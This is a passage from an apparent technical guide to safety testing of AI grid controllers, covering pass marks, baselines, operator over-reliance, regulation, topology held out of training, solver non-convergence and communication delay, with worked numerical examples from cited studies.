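- Instability: after a switching action, groups of generators swing against each other more and more strongly, although the steady-state calculation found nothing wrong.
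- Action on false data: a wrong breaker position or meter reading leads the controller to treat an overload that doesn't exist, and the treatment causes a real one.
- No answer in time: the program stalls, or its answer arrives after the grid has changed.

Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of AI failures across many utility applications, using criteria that included the size and length of outages, danger to people and damage to equipment. They gave autonomous grid control their highest rating. In one of their examples, corrupted frequency or phase-angle data causes a controller to separate parts of the grid or reclose lines without reason. The ratings are expert judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the real severity depends on how a utility uses the software.

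They also split the performance of an AI system into availability, accuracy and delay, and they want delay to include the longest computing time under heavy load. This is sensible for a grid controller, because a program that searches through possible actions will often need the most time when the grid is congested. Its average speed over a quiet month is therefore a poor guide to its speed during congestion.

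### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the controller may act. The running example uses the following domain, with invented figures.

| Condition | The controller may act when |
|---|---|
| Lines out of service | At most two are out for planned work, and at most three in total |
| Substations | At most three depart from their standard arrangement, and the grid is in one piece |
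| Demand | Total demand is between 40% and 100% of the highest on record |
| Age of data | The measurements behind the state estimate are at most 90 seconds old |
| Quality of data | At least 95% of readings are present, the estimator has found a solution, and breaker positions agree with measured flows wherever the controller would switch |
| Commands | Substations confirm each command within 30 seconds |

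The allowance for a third missing line leaves room for one unplanned loss. If the limit were two, a grid with two lines out for maintenance would leave the domain as soon as lightning disconnected another, and the controller would stop when the operator most needed help. A limit of three still allows 1,072,632 combinations of missing lines, not counting substation arrangements, so testers can only sample them.

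The domain must also define what stopping means. Here, the controller makes no new proposals, cancels commands it has not yet sent and alerts the operator. It leaves redispatch already under way in place, because withdrawing half of a 75 MW change could bring an overload back.

A developer can make the tests easier for any controller to pass by narrowing the domain, and the operator can check for this in its archive. Suppose the grid met all six of the domain's conditions in 90% of last year's hours, but in only 40% of the hours with an overload. The controller would then be unusable in most of the overload hours it was bought to handle.

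### Why an average hides rare blackouts

Suppose a benchmark awards up to 100 points a day. A cautious controller earns 95 points every day and never causes a blackout. A second controller runs lines closer to their limits and earns 97 points on ordinary days, but one day in 1,000 it causes a blackout and earns zero. Its average is 0.999 × 97, or 96.9, so it ranks first even though it would black out the grid about once every three years. A 100-day test has a 90% chance of containing no blackout, in which case the second controller averages 97.

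The designers could subtract points for a blackout. For the two controllers to tie, a blackout day would have to score minus 1,903 points, or minus 19,903 if blackouts happened only once in 10,000 days. The ranking therefore depends on a penalty that somebody has to choose and on a blackout frequency that a short test cannot measure. It is simpler to count blackouts separately and set a limit on them.

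Accuracy figures have the same weakness. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the Texas reliability body Texas RE, trained a program to label the buses of a small distribution grid as normal or at risk of bad voltage. It labelled 38 of 45 test buses correctly (84%) but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. Nearly half of the test buses were at risk, which is unlikely on a healthy grid. If only one bus in 100 were at risk, and the program missed at-risk buses and gave false warnings about normal ones at the same rates, its accuracy would rise to 92%. It would still miss almost a quarter of the at-risk buses, and about 11 of every 12 warnings would be false.

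Dziho offers the program as a teaching example and lists its limits, including that it covered only one power flow and no contingencies. But the arithmetic applies to any controller for which dangerous cases are rare. Testers need the number of dangerous cases, the number the controller handled badly and the number of harmless cases it disturbed.

### Reference controllers

A failure rate means little until it is compared with what would have happened without the AI controller. Four baselines are useful, and each has a different limitation.

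A no-op controller, which does nothing, shows how many scenarios resolve themselves, for instance because demand falls in the evening. The existing rules, such as standing instructions to reconnect a line or redispatch certain plants, show what the grid would lose or gain if the new controller replaced them. Both take little compute to run, but the test's own rules can distort their results. Under the AI4RealNet attack rule, for example, a controller that only reconnected lines did worse than one that did nothing.

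Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep flows and voltages within limits. A version that also enforces the N-1 rule and can change the topology can show whether a failure was avoidable. It has exact data and can act immediately, so a real controller should not be expected to match it. Simpler versions keep the topology fixed or use the DC approximation, so they may fail to solve a scenario that has a solution.

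Human operators are the most relevant reference and the most expensive. They need the same screens, delays and time as in the control room, and a few dozen scenarios may take several days. Crews also differ, so one crew's result is only a rough guide. But without human operators as a reference, nobody can tell whether the controller improves on present practice. Stewart and colleagues argue that not using AI also carries risks, and they rate the consequences of not using it for autonomous grid control as moderate.

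Testers learn more from the references when they compare them scenario by scenario. Suppose the 118-bus controller faces 1,000 overloads and clears 930. In 600 of them, the overload would have cleared without any action. The optimiser can clear another 350 and finds no solution for the last 50. The controller clears 595 of the 600 and 335 of the 350.

Of the controller's 70 failures, 50 were probably unavoidable, 15 were overloads it could have relieved, and 5 would not have happened if it had done nothing. Those five deserve the most attention, but the overall score of 93% doesn't distinguish them from the other failures.

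### Setting the pass marks

A pass mark should be based on how much harm the grid's owner will accept. Suppose the owner of the 118-bus grid will tolerate a harmful switching action about once in three years. At 3,650 actions a year, an automatic controller may then do harm at most once in roughly 10,000 actions. An advisory controller may make ten times as many harmful proposals, one in 1,000, provided operators catch nine out of ten of them. Both limits let about 0.37 harmful actions a year reach the grid.

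The other marks in the table are also invented. No standard prescribes them.

| Hazard | What testers measure | Pass mark for advice | Pass mark for automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload left standing | Overloads back within rating in 15 minutes, out of those the optimiser can relieve | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| Harmful switching | Actions that create or worsen an overload, now or after any single loss, compared with doing nothing | At most 1 in 1,000 proposals, and operators reject at least 90% of harmful ones | At most 1 in 10,000 actions |
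| Voltage collapse | Voltages at 95 to 105% of nominal after the action, with room for 5% more demand | No new breach in any test | No new breach in any test |
| Instability | Damping ratio of at least 3% after the action | No new breach in any test | No new breach in any test |
| Action on false data | Cases outside the data limits of the operating domain in which the controller stops | At least 99% | At least 99.9% |
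| No answer in time | Runs that finish within 30 seconds | At least 99% | At least 99.9%, and no late command reaches the grid |
| Blackout from any cause | Blackouts that existing rules or inaction would have avoided | None in any test | None in any test |

A damping ratio of 3% means that each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before. Testers can measure the damping ratio only with a dynamic simulator. The tools they need therefore depend on which pass marks they choose, and a team with only a steady-state simulator has to leave the instability row blank.

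Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety if there were only 20 tests, so test results should include the number of tests. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trials without a failure.

The controller that cleared 930 of 1,000 overloads would fail these criteria. It relieved 335 of the 350 relievable overloads, or 96%, which is enough for advice but not for automatic action. It also did harm in five scenarios. Even if it made three proposals in every scenario, one proposal in 600 would be harmful, which is above the limit for either mode.

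Testers need a separate rule for simulation error. Stewart and colleagues write that inaccuracies in simulated data can add up to margins of around 10%. A line at 95% of its rating in the simulator could be at about 105% on the real grid. In the running example, testers treat every simulated loading between 90% and 100% as unresolved and repeat the calculation in a model that engineers have checked against measurements.

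It is also worth checking that the marks are achievable. After a line trips, up to 70 seconds can pass before the state estimate reflects it. If the controller has just finished a run, another five minutes pass before the next. Computing the command can take 30 seconds, and sending it another 30. This leaves power plants just under eight of the 15 minutes to change their output. At 5 to 10 MW a minute, they can change it by 39 to 78 MW.

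If an operator needs three minutes to check the proposal, this falls to between 24 and 48 MW. The 75 MW redispatch from the three-line example would then come too late, even though the proposal was correct. To keep human approval from causing some of the failures it is supposed to prevent, the developers could start a run at every alarm instead of waiting for the next scheduled one, or rely more on preventive action.

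### Advice that operators accept without checking

The lower pass marks for advisory systems are justified only if operators reject 90% of harmful recommendations. If operators approve everything, 3.65 harmful actions a year reach the grid instead of 0.37, and the system is in effect an automatic controller tested to a lower standard.

The catch rate will probably fall because operators rarely see a harmful proposal. At ten proposals a day, a harmful one appears about once in 100 days. An operator who works one shift in five sees one about every 500 days, with about 1,000 harmless proposals in between. Stewart and colleagues list dependency on AI as a risk in its own right, because people stop making manual checks and faults stay hidden until they matter. They also cite a NERC report's warning that people often assume an AI system reasons the way they do.

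Testers can measure the catch rate by mixing harmful proposals into sessions on a control-room simulator and counting how many the operators reject. The sessions should run at realistic speed, with alarms and phone calls, and the harmful proposals should look plausible. The measured rate will probably be higher than the rate at work, because the operators know they are being watched and see harmful proposals far more often than usual. A measured rate of 90% is therefore better treated as an upper limit.

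Operators can also use a tool too little for it to improve safety. Swissgrid's staff, for example, hardly used the advisory version of their balancing software. A trial should therefore record how many useful proposals operators reject. If the control room shares responsibility for a line with a neighbouring control room that lacks the tool, the trial should include both. Stewart and colleagues mention a RAND study that found misaligned decisions when some grid operators had AI assistance and others did not.

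Automatic action needs more evidence because no operator reviews the controller's commands before they reach the breaker. The assessment therefore focuses on how the controller behaves when data are wrong, commands are lost or a sequence of actions is interrupted. Developers also have to show that the controller recognises when it has left its operating domain, and that an operator who has not been following its decisions can take over within minutes.

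A controller's good record as an adviser provides only part of this evidence. Suppose operators approve 3,300 of its proposals in a year and reject 350, and nothing goes wrong. The record contains outcomes only for the approved proposals. The rejected ones were the most likely to cause trouble, and an automatic controller would have carried them out. Operators' archives are weak evidence about a new controller for the same reason. Testers can partly fill this gap by simulating every rejected proposal from the grid state recorded at the time.

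### What regulators and official bodies require

None of the main official documents on AI in power grids gives a binding pass mark for a controller, and few describe a test.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans, and must resist manipulated inputs. The article does not specify what level is appropriate or how to test for it.

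According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include electricity supply. But the electricity entry covers only AI used as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply, and it is unclear whether a congestion controller is one.

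The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover a controller that can black out a city. The preamble, however, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A developer could therefore argue that the definition excludes a controller that chooses the grid's topology, because that is part of ordinary operation. The first reading makes more sense for a controller that opens breakers by itself, because the danger comes from its failure, whatever it is called. The case is weaker for an advisory tool, and the Act also exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human decision. Operators who approve every recommendation would undermine that exemption in practice, and Article 14, on human oversight, requires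 that the people in charge be able to recognise over-reliance on a system's output.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy, consistency and robustness are good proxies for the performance of AI agents, which act over long sequences with little supervision. They are writing about general-purpose agents, but their objection also applies to grid controllers. Each action a controller takes changes the grid state in which it makes its next choice, so it could choose well in 99% of separate snapshots and still bring the grid into an unsafe state over an afternoon.

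The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of a neural network. Engineers could try to prove, for instance, that the 118-bus controller proposes the same action when every flow reading shifts by up to 2%. They would still have to choose which property to prove and how large a shift to allow. Such a proof also covers only the network's output, so a controller that proposed the same harmful action throughout the range would pass.

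In the United States, NERC has published a white paper with non-binding guidance on AI in real-time operations. Binding steps since then have treated AI mainly as a consumer of electricity. On 16 July, FERC, the federal energy regulator, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that gave NERC until the end of December to file standards for computational loads. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal in November. Such rules could improve the load models that testers use, but they don't cover software that controls the grid.

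In November, FERC also issued its first compliance guidance on the use of AI, for energy traders. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists regular back-testing and audits among the recommendations. Back-testing runs a strategy on past data, which may suit a trader whose orders barely affect prices. For a grid controller, back-testing has the same weaknesses as any replay of old records.

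New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI in September 2026. Utility Dive reports that utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses along with their policies and procedures, which the regulator will judge against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The regulator's concerns include misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", and it says the extent of AI use in the state's utilities is still unclear. An inventory is therefore a reasonable start, but the order as reported includes no test method or pass mark.

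The Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart and colleagues gives the most practical advice, though it lists the lack of any standardised way to test AI for safe use on the grid as a risk. It recommends testing with edge cases, slightly corrupted inputs and realistic simulation, and says utilities should record the scenarios, results and limitations. It also contains the only figure that resembles a pass mark: in a pilot, 99% of the AI's recommendations prove correct before a utility automates a function.

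Stewart and colleagues offer the 99% as an example, and it should not go into a test plan unchanged, because correct decisions to do nothing inflate such a figure, just as they inflate agreement with operators' records. The 118-bus controller acts in only about ten of its 288 decisions a day, so it could reach 99% even if more than a quarter of its actions were wrong.

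## Testing changes in network topology

A grid's topology changes when maintenance crews take lines out of service, when lightning disconnects them, and every time a switching controller acts. The same generation and demand then produce different power flows, so a controller that did well on the old topology may do badly on the new one. Testing it with more weeks of weather and demand data won't reveal this if the topology stays the same.

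### How a lost line changes the flows

The line outage distribution factor puts a number on the change. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, define LODFᵢⱼ as the fraction of line *j*'s flow that moves to line *i* when *j* goes out. With *f* for the flows before the outage, the new flow on *i* is

*f*ᵢ + LODFᵢⱼ × *f*ⱼ.

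In the DC approximation, the factor depends only on the topology and the reactances. Suppose one extra megawatt enters the grid at one end of line *j* and leaves at the other, and let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of it that flows through line *i*. Then LODFᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ⱼ). In the three-line grid, 0.4 MW flows through line A, 0.4 MW through B and 0.2 MW through C, so the factor for B when A trips is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

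When C is out for maintenance and 400 MW flows to the city, A and B carry 200 MW each. An extra megawatt would split equally between them, so the factor for B rises to 0.5/0.5 = 1. If A trips, B has to carry all 400 MW, 114% of its rating. A controller that still uses the old factor predicts 200 + ⅔ × 200 = 333 MW, which is within the rating, so it does nothing to prepare. Its prediction is 67 MW too low because the old factor assigns that power to C. The AI4RealNet controller used similarly outdated factors throughout.

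The factors cannot describe an outage that splits the grid into separate islands. This happens when line *j* is the only path between its two ends, in which case *p*ⱼ is 1 and the formula's denominator is zero.

A neural network has no explicit table of factors, but training fits its weights to the flow patterns of the training grids, which has much the same effect. An ordinary fully connected network also needs a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the input size for a battery controller as 2 + *N* + 2*B* numbers, for *N* buses and *B* batteries. With four batteries, a 34-bus grid needs 44 numbers and a 69-bus grid needs 79, so a controller built for the first cannot take the state of the second as input. If operators reconfigure the 34-bus grid, the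 input still fits, but none of the 44 numbers indicates which lines are in service, so the controller can detect the change only indirectly, from the voltages at the batteries.

Graph neural networks avoid the problem of input size. They treat pieces of equipment as nodes and connections as edges, and repeatedly combine each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights at every node. The topology is then part of the input, and the same model can run on a grid of any size, though its output will not necessarily be good on every grid.

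### Counting the cases

At a substation with two busbars, each of the *d* elements can connect to either one, which gives 2^*d* assignments. Swapping the busbars produces the same grid, so at most 2^(*d*−1) assignments are distinct, which is 8 for four elements and 512 for ten. *PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single substation on a 118-bus grid with 65,000 possible configurations, roughly what the formula gives for 17 elements.

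Not all of these assignments are usable. Of the eight for four elements, one keeps everything together, three form two pairs, and four leave one element alone on a busbar. A generator or load left alone is cut off, and a line left alone is connected to nothing. Van der Sar and colleagues note that Grid2Op now excludes assignments that isolate an element by default, along with those that leave a busbar without any line.

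Outages also change the number of possible busbar assignments at a substation. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* that a controller cannot move a disconnected line end between busbars, so an action from its library may become infeasible. A ten-element substation with one line out has 256 assignments instead of 512.

For the 118-bus controller, testers can run all 186 single-line outages. Combining each outage with the 512 assignments of just one ten-element substation gives 95,232 cases, so testers have to sample these combinations. A better sample than a purely random one starts with arrangements from the operators' archive and the maintenance plan, and topologies that the controller reaches in closed-loop tests, and then adds random arrangements. Most random arrangements would never occur.

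### Splitting the tests by topology

Most studies separate training and test data by time. Degenkolb and colleagues trained controllers on a 14-bus grid and tested them on the same grid, using load and generation series that were absent from training. Their best graph neural network completed 96.7% of the test episodes, and a fully connected network completed 92.9%. This was a fair way to compare neural network designs, which was their purpose, but it did not show how the controllers would perform on a different grid.

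To split by topology, testers list the topologies before training starts and set some aside for testing. A reinforcement learning controller switches lines while it learns, so it can reach a reserved topology during training unless the simulator blocks the action or ends the episode. Lines A and B in the three-line grid are electrically identical, so training on the loss of B is nearly the same as training on the loss of A. To keep such near-duplicates out of training, testers can use outage factors to group the outages that push power onto the same lines and reserve the whole group. Developers also need a separate set of topologies for tuning, or they will end up tuning the controller to the test set.

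The reserved set should cover more than missing lines.

| Change | How to create it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Planned outage | Remove the line at a time the controller knows in advance | Whether it prepares, and whether the grid could survive another loss during the work |
| Unplanned outage | Trip the line without warning, including at peak demand | Whether overloads clear in 15 minutes |
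| Busbar split | Start from an arrangement the controller did not choose | Whether its actions suit the split substation |
| New line | Add the line to the grid without retraining | Whether the controller accepts the new input, and whether it uses the line sensibly |
| Islanding | Trip the only link to part of the grid | Whether it stops and alerts the operator |

New lines and islanding need extra work. A controller with fixed inputs will usually need retraining when a line is added, and the retrained version has to repeat the earlier tests because its weights have changed. Grid2Op can't be used to test islanding without modification, because it ends the episode when the grid splits, so testers can't see what the controller would have done next.

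After each action, testers should also simulate the loss of each line, one at a time. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) combines the results into a score. A line gets 1 if its loss causes no overload and 0 if it does, and the worst 20% of lines receive 95% of the weight. If 4 of 20 losses cause an overload, the plain average is 0.80 and the weighted score is 0.05. The weighted score is useful for ranking controllers, but an operator will learn more from the names of the four lines.

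### The moment of change

When a test starts with the line already out, the grid has settled and the controller has an up-to-date picture of it. Real outages can happen at any point in the controller's cycle, so testers should trip the line at several points: just before the controller reads the grid's state, while it computes, and after it has sent a command but before the breaker moves.

Suppose the three-line grid carries 500 MW and the controller, which checks only present flows, sends a command to open C. A and B would then carry 250 MW each. But A trips before the breaker on C moves. B would carry 333 MW, within its rating, if C stayed in service, but the pending command opens C and leaves B carrying all 500 MW, or 143% of its rating. A controller that cancelled pending commands after any topology change would have avoided this overload. Tests of the settled state alone would not distinguish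 the two controllers.

### Giving the controller the wrong topology

Testers can also leave the grid unchanged and falsify one breaker position in the data. Tests should include both a line that is out but appears to be in service and a line that is in service but appears to be out. The first error is usually more dangerous, because the controller's calculations include capacity that doesn't exist, as in the 400 MW example. The second is more likely to cause needless redispatch.

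The operating domain of the 118-bus controller requires it to stop when breaker positions disagree with measured flows. This disagreement is easy to detect on a heavily used line. At a transfer of 400 MW, line C should carry 80 MW, so a reading of zero clearly conflicts with a breaker reported as closed. On a line that normally carries 2 MW, a meter with a typical error of 3 MW can't reliably show whether the line is open. The test should include such lines, and testers should record what the controller does when it fails to stop and compare the outcome with doing nothing. Wrong line parameters cause similar errors even when every breaker position is right, and should be covered in the tests of faulty model inputs.

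### A controller on networks it had not seen

The clearest evidence on held-out topologies comes from *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* by de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), who trained neural networks to imitate two slow search programs on a 14-bus grid. They trained on examples from the full network and six networks that each lacked one line, and held out two more networks, one without line 1 and one without line 3. They evaluated the controllers in three regimes: the full network, planned outages with a fixed line missing, and unplanned outages, which follow the twice-daily random rule of Manczak and colleagues.

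The table compares a fully connected network with the paper's best graph network, whose edges also link equipment on opposite busbars of a substation. The last column gives results for the same kind of graph network after training on the two held-out power networks.

| | Fully connected | Graph network | Graph network trained on held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action as the expert, familiar networks | 76.6% | 78.5% | – |
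| Same action as the expert, held-out networks | 34.7% | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Days completed, familiar outages | 86.3% | 87.8% | – |
| Days completed, held-out outages | 83.7% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Days completed, held-out outages, with each action simulated first | 87.9% | 91.5% | 95.0% |

The two designs differ in accuracy by two percentage points on familiar networks and by 30 points on the held-out networks. Splitting the data by time would not have revealed the larger gap.

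The difference in completed days is much smaller. De Jong and colleagues suggest this is because several actions often work equally well, so a controller can disagree with the expert and still keep the grid running, and because many of the errors fall on a few difficult days. Accuracy therefore exaggerates the danger, but completed days can understate it, since a controller that did nothing completed 54.2% of the days with held-out outages.

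The graph network handled new topologies less well than a network that had trained on them. It failed on 12.0% of days with the held-out outages, compared with 7.3% for the trained network. The graph network's own success rates, 87.8% with familiar outages and 88.0% with held-out ones, hide this difference because the held-out outages were easier. Doing nothing succeeded on 54.2% of days with the held-out outages and 46.6% with the familiar ones.

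Averaging over topologies hides another weakness. On familiar networks, the graph network matched the expert in 78.5% of cases overall, but in only 64.1% when a substation was split, compared with 95.3% when none was. The unsplit topology raised the average because it made up 46% of the test cases.

These results come from a grid with 20 lines, only two of which were held out. The search program could already operate the six training networks well, and the training data excluded days on which the experts failed. The gap could easily be wider on a larger grid with harder outages.

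### Power-flow predictors and larger grids

Some designs replace the power-flow solver with a neural network because it is much faster, but the network's errors would undermine any controller that uses it to screen actions. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of five predictors trained only on intact grids of 14 and 118 buses. When one random line was disconnected, the mean squared error rose by a factor of 8 to 70. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error grew by a factor of about three to eight.

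The predictor with the lowest error on the intact 118-bus grid (0.113) had the second highest after a line outage (7.897), so anyone who chose a model by its score on the normal topology would have picked one of the least suitable for contingency analysis. Errors were larger when the missing line belonged to a well-connected bus (8.49, against 6.50 for a bus with a median number of lines), so tests should include outages at well-connected buses.

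Including a line outage in one of every ten training examples cut the largest model's error after an outage on the 14-bus grid from 1.467 to 0.078. The test cases were new, but the grid has only 20 lines and the outages were random, so most of the lines missing in testing had probably also been missing in some training examples. The result supports including outages in the training data, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle topologies absent from training.

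Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) tried a harder transfer in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*. They trained three graph networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid, measuring error by how far the predicted powers at each bus were from balancing. Training on all three small grids together did about as well as training on the best single one, but worse than training on the 500-bus grid itself. Randomly varying the electrical properties of lines cut one network's error by 54.6%. Removing two extra random lines or generators from each training case helped one network but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the resulting grids had no feasible state.

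These results are more consistent than they first appear. Including outages in the training data helps a network on the same grid, and Sanghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on single outages improved results on double ones. It doesn't reliably prepare the network for a different grid. A grid that gains a line or two each year is closer to the same-grid case, but training with random outages still doesn't replace a test on topologies held out of training.

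Results for controllers on new grids are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that graph neural networks reduced voltage violations, but had no consistent advantage over ordinary neural networks when transferred to reconfigured grids. Transfer between the 34-bus and 69-bus systems without retraining made violations worse. *HetGPS* (2026) reports better results for an electric-car charging controller moved to two other grids without retraining. With a safety filter on, it violated limits 0.75% and 0.57% of the time over 100 days, against 0.94% and 0.51% for controllers trained on those grids. However, the operating conditions matched those in training, and the team rebuilt the connection list and voltage sensitivities from each new grid's data, so the success depended on the controller having the right topology.

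A test of transfer also needs to be hard enough that some controllers fail it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports near-full survival on an unseen grid, with an average of 190.2 steps over 20 episodes. If episodes last at most 200 steps, that could mean 19 complete episodes and one collapse after four steps. On a larger grid, all four versions of the controller survived for 200 steps, including the one without the safety layer or the hierarchy, so that test provides little evidence about which design generalises.

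### When the solver finds no answer

Power-flow programs usually start from a guess and correct it until power balances at every bus. Sometimes the corrections never settle, either because the grid has no steady state, which on real equipment would mean voltage collapse, or because the method failed to reach a solution that exists. Rivera and colleagues note that solvers often have trouble converging near the limit of what a grid can carry, and that no solution exists beyond it. Missing results therefore tend to cluster around the most dangerous cases.

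In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) tested a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of past states and actions, as a frequency controller on a 140-bus model. The contingency test tripped the 20 most heavily loaded lines and the 20 largest generators. All 20 generator trips produced a solution, but only one of the 20 line trips did.

Shamseldein first attributes the other 19 to "voltage-collapse trajectories", and then to a known weakness of the test grid and the solver, not the controller. If the voltage collapsed, these 19 outages are dangerous, but if the solver failed, they remain untested. The controller did not pass them in either case. Running the same trips without the controller, and with a different solver, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the grid collapsed whatever the controller did, the grid would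 have failed the N-1 rule from the start and would be a poor choice for this test.

The paper reports the failures openly and proposes a better solver. It states that frequency stayed at 60 hertz in every converged case, but only 21 of the 40 trips converged. The simulator also enforces power balance at each step, which keeps the frequency near 60 hertz with any controller. For line trips, the success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

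A simple rule prevents most of this confusion:

1. Report every run without a solution, with the outage and the controller's last action.
2. Check whether the grid has split into islands, then rerun the case from another starting point and with another solver. A continuation method, which approaches the difficult case in small steps from one that has a solution, suits cases near voltage collapse.
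3. Repeat the case with the do-nothing controller, to see whether the action caused the problem.
4. Count whatever remains unresolved as a failure when comparing the result with the pass mark.

Suppose the 118-bus controller faces 200 overloads that the optimiser can relieve. It clears 184 and fails to clear 6, and the solver finds no answer for the other 10. The controller scores 97% (184 of 190) if those 10 are dropped and 92% (184 of 200) if they count as failures, so the choice determines whether it meets the 95% mark for an advisory system. Now suppose a second solver shows that seven of the 10 end within limits, one ends in an overload and two still have no solution. The controller then passes with 95.5% (191 of 200), so rerunning the unsolved cases can also benefit the developer. The two that remain unsolved should be tested in a dynamic simulation before anyone relies on the result.

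Testers should report smaller exclusions just as openly. De Jong and colleagues dropped three of their 1,000 scenarios because the solver failed for reasons unrelated to the controller, which could hardly change their results. Degenkolb and colleagues averaged the results of one graph design over three training runs because the other two had failed numerically. They say so under their table, but a reader who sees only the 95.2% average would not guess that two of the five runs produced no usable controller. Cases can also be excluded before testing begins. The main procedure for building *PF∆* keeps only cases for which a solver found a solution. *PF∆* deliberately includes cases close to the limit, but testers who want to know how a model behaves beyond the limit have to supply their own.

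## Testing communication delay and lost messages

A controller can have the right topology and still do harm if information reaches it too late. The standard Grid2Op tasks leave out delay, so a good score on them doesn't measure how well a controller handles it. Testers have to add the delay themselves, which requires finding out where it comes from.

### The delay budget

A delay budget lists how long each stage takes between an event on the grid and the controller's response. Detailed field measurements exist for a damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line that runs from the Washington–Oregon border to Southern California. The controller uses the electronics at each end of the line to vary the power it carries, in order to calm swings between the north and south of the western North American grid. Such swings contributed to the 1996 breakup of that grid, which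 left nearly 7.5 million people without power. The controller uses a fixed formula, but a learned controller on the same equipment would face the same delays.

Wilches-Bernal, Pierre and colleagues timed the stages in tests in September 2016 (*Time Delay Definitions and Characterization in the Pacific DC Intertie*, 2017). The table shows their results beside the example figures for the 118-bus controller.

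| Stage | Pacific damping controller | 118-bus congestion controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | At least 50 ms | Up to 4 s until the next scan |
| Network | About 10 ms | 1 s |
| State estimation | None | Up to 60 s of waiting, then 5 s of computing |
| Queueing and computation | About 11 ms | Up to 5 minutes until the next run, then up to 30 s |
| Command and actuation | About 11 ms | Up to 30 s for the command, then 7.5 to 15 minutes for a 75 MW redispatch |
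| Total | 82 ms on average, 113 ms at worst | About 8 to 22 minutes for the redispatch |

More than half of the Pacific controller's delay arises inside the PMU. The device calculates each phasor from six samples spread over 100 ms and timestamps the result at the middle of that period, so the reading is at least 50 ms old when it enters the network. Readings arrive an average of 60 ms after their timestamp, which leaves 10 ms for the network. A faster network would therefore barely reduce the delay.

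Comparable figures for SCADA are harder to find because documents tend to give the reporting interval instead of the delay. *Synchrophasor Applications for Wide Area* gives an interval of four to six seconds, so the latest SCADA reading is on average two to three seconds old, plus any transmission time.

### When a damping signal feeds the swing

During a swing between two regions, the generators in one region run slightly fast while those in the other run slightly slow, and half a cycle later the roles are reversed. A damping controller takes power out of the fast region and sends it to the slow one. If the command arrives late, the generators have already begun to change over. Engineers express the lateness as a phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the command trails the swing:

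lag in degrees = 360 × frequency in hertz × delay in seconds.

If the controller is weak enough not to change the shape of the swing, the damping it still provides is proportional to the cosine of the lag. For a swing of 0.5 Hz, which takes two seconds per cycle:

| Delay | Phase lag | Damping effect, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 18° | 95% |
| 0.2 s | 36° | 81% |
| 0.5 s | 90° | None |
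| 0.6 s | 108° | −31%: the controller feeds the swing |
| 1.0 s | 180° | −100% |

The grid has some damping of its own, so the swing doesn't necessarily grow as soon as the lag passes 90 degrees. Suppose the natural damping ratio is 2% and the controller would add 6 percentage points without delay. The total stays above the 3% pass mark of the running example until the lag reaches 80 degrees, a delay of 0.45 s. The swing starts to grow only at 109 degrees, or 0.61 s. Testers could report either delay as the delay margin, the largest delay the controller can tolerate, so they have to say which criterion they used.

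The controller can tolerate less delay when swings are faster. The lag reaches 90 degrees at a delay of 1/(4*f*), where *f* is the swing frequency. That delay is 0.63 s for a 0.4 Hz swing but only 0.17 s for a 1.5 Hz swing between neighbouring generators. *PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) reports that the main swings of the western grid lie between 0.2 and 0.8 Hz. Even with the worst measured delay of 113 ms, the lag at 0.8 Hz is 33 degrees, which leaves 84% of the damping.

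The same controller tolerates less delay at higher frequencies. An 82 ms delay alone causes a phase lag of 90 degrees at about 3 Hz, and filters and the line's electronics add more. Schoenwald and colleagues found that the controller could slightly amplify forced oscillations (those that equipment keeps driving) between 3 and 5 Hz. They consider this a minor problem because oscillations above 1 Hz don't spread far from their source.

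They also found that a stronger response reduces the safety margin. The controller changes the line's power by a set number of megawatts for each millihertz of frequency difference between north and south. They recommend 9 to 12 MW per millihertz, regard 14 as the highest prudent setting, and expect instability near 28. A delay margin measured at one setting doesn't hold for a higher one, so the test has to be repeated after retuning as well as after retraining.

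### The slow controller and the grid that no longer exists

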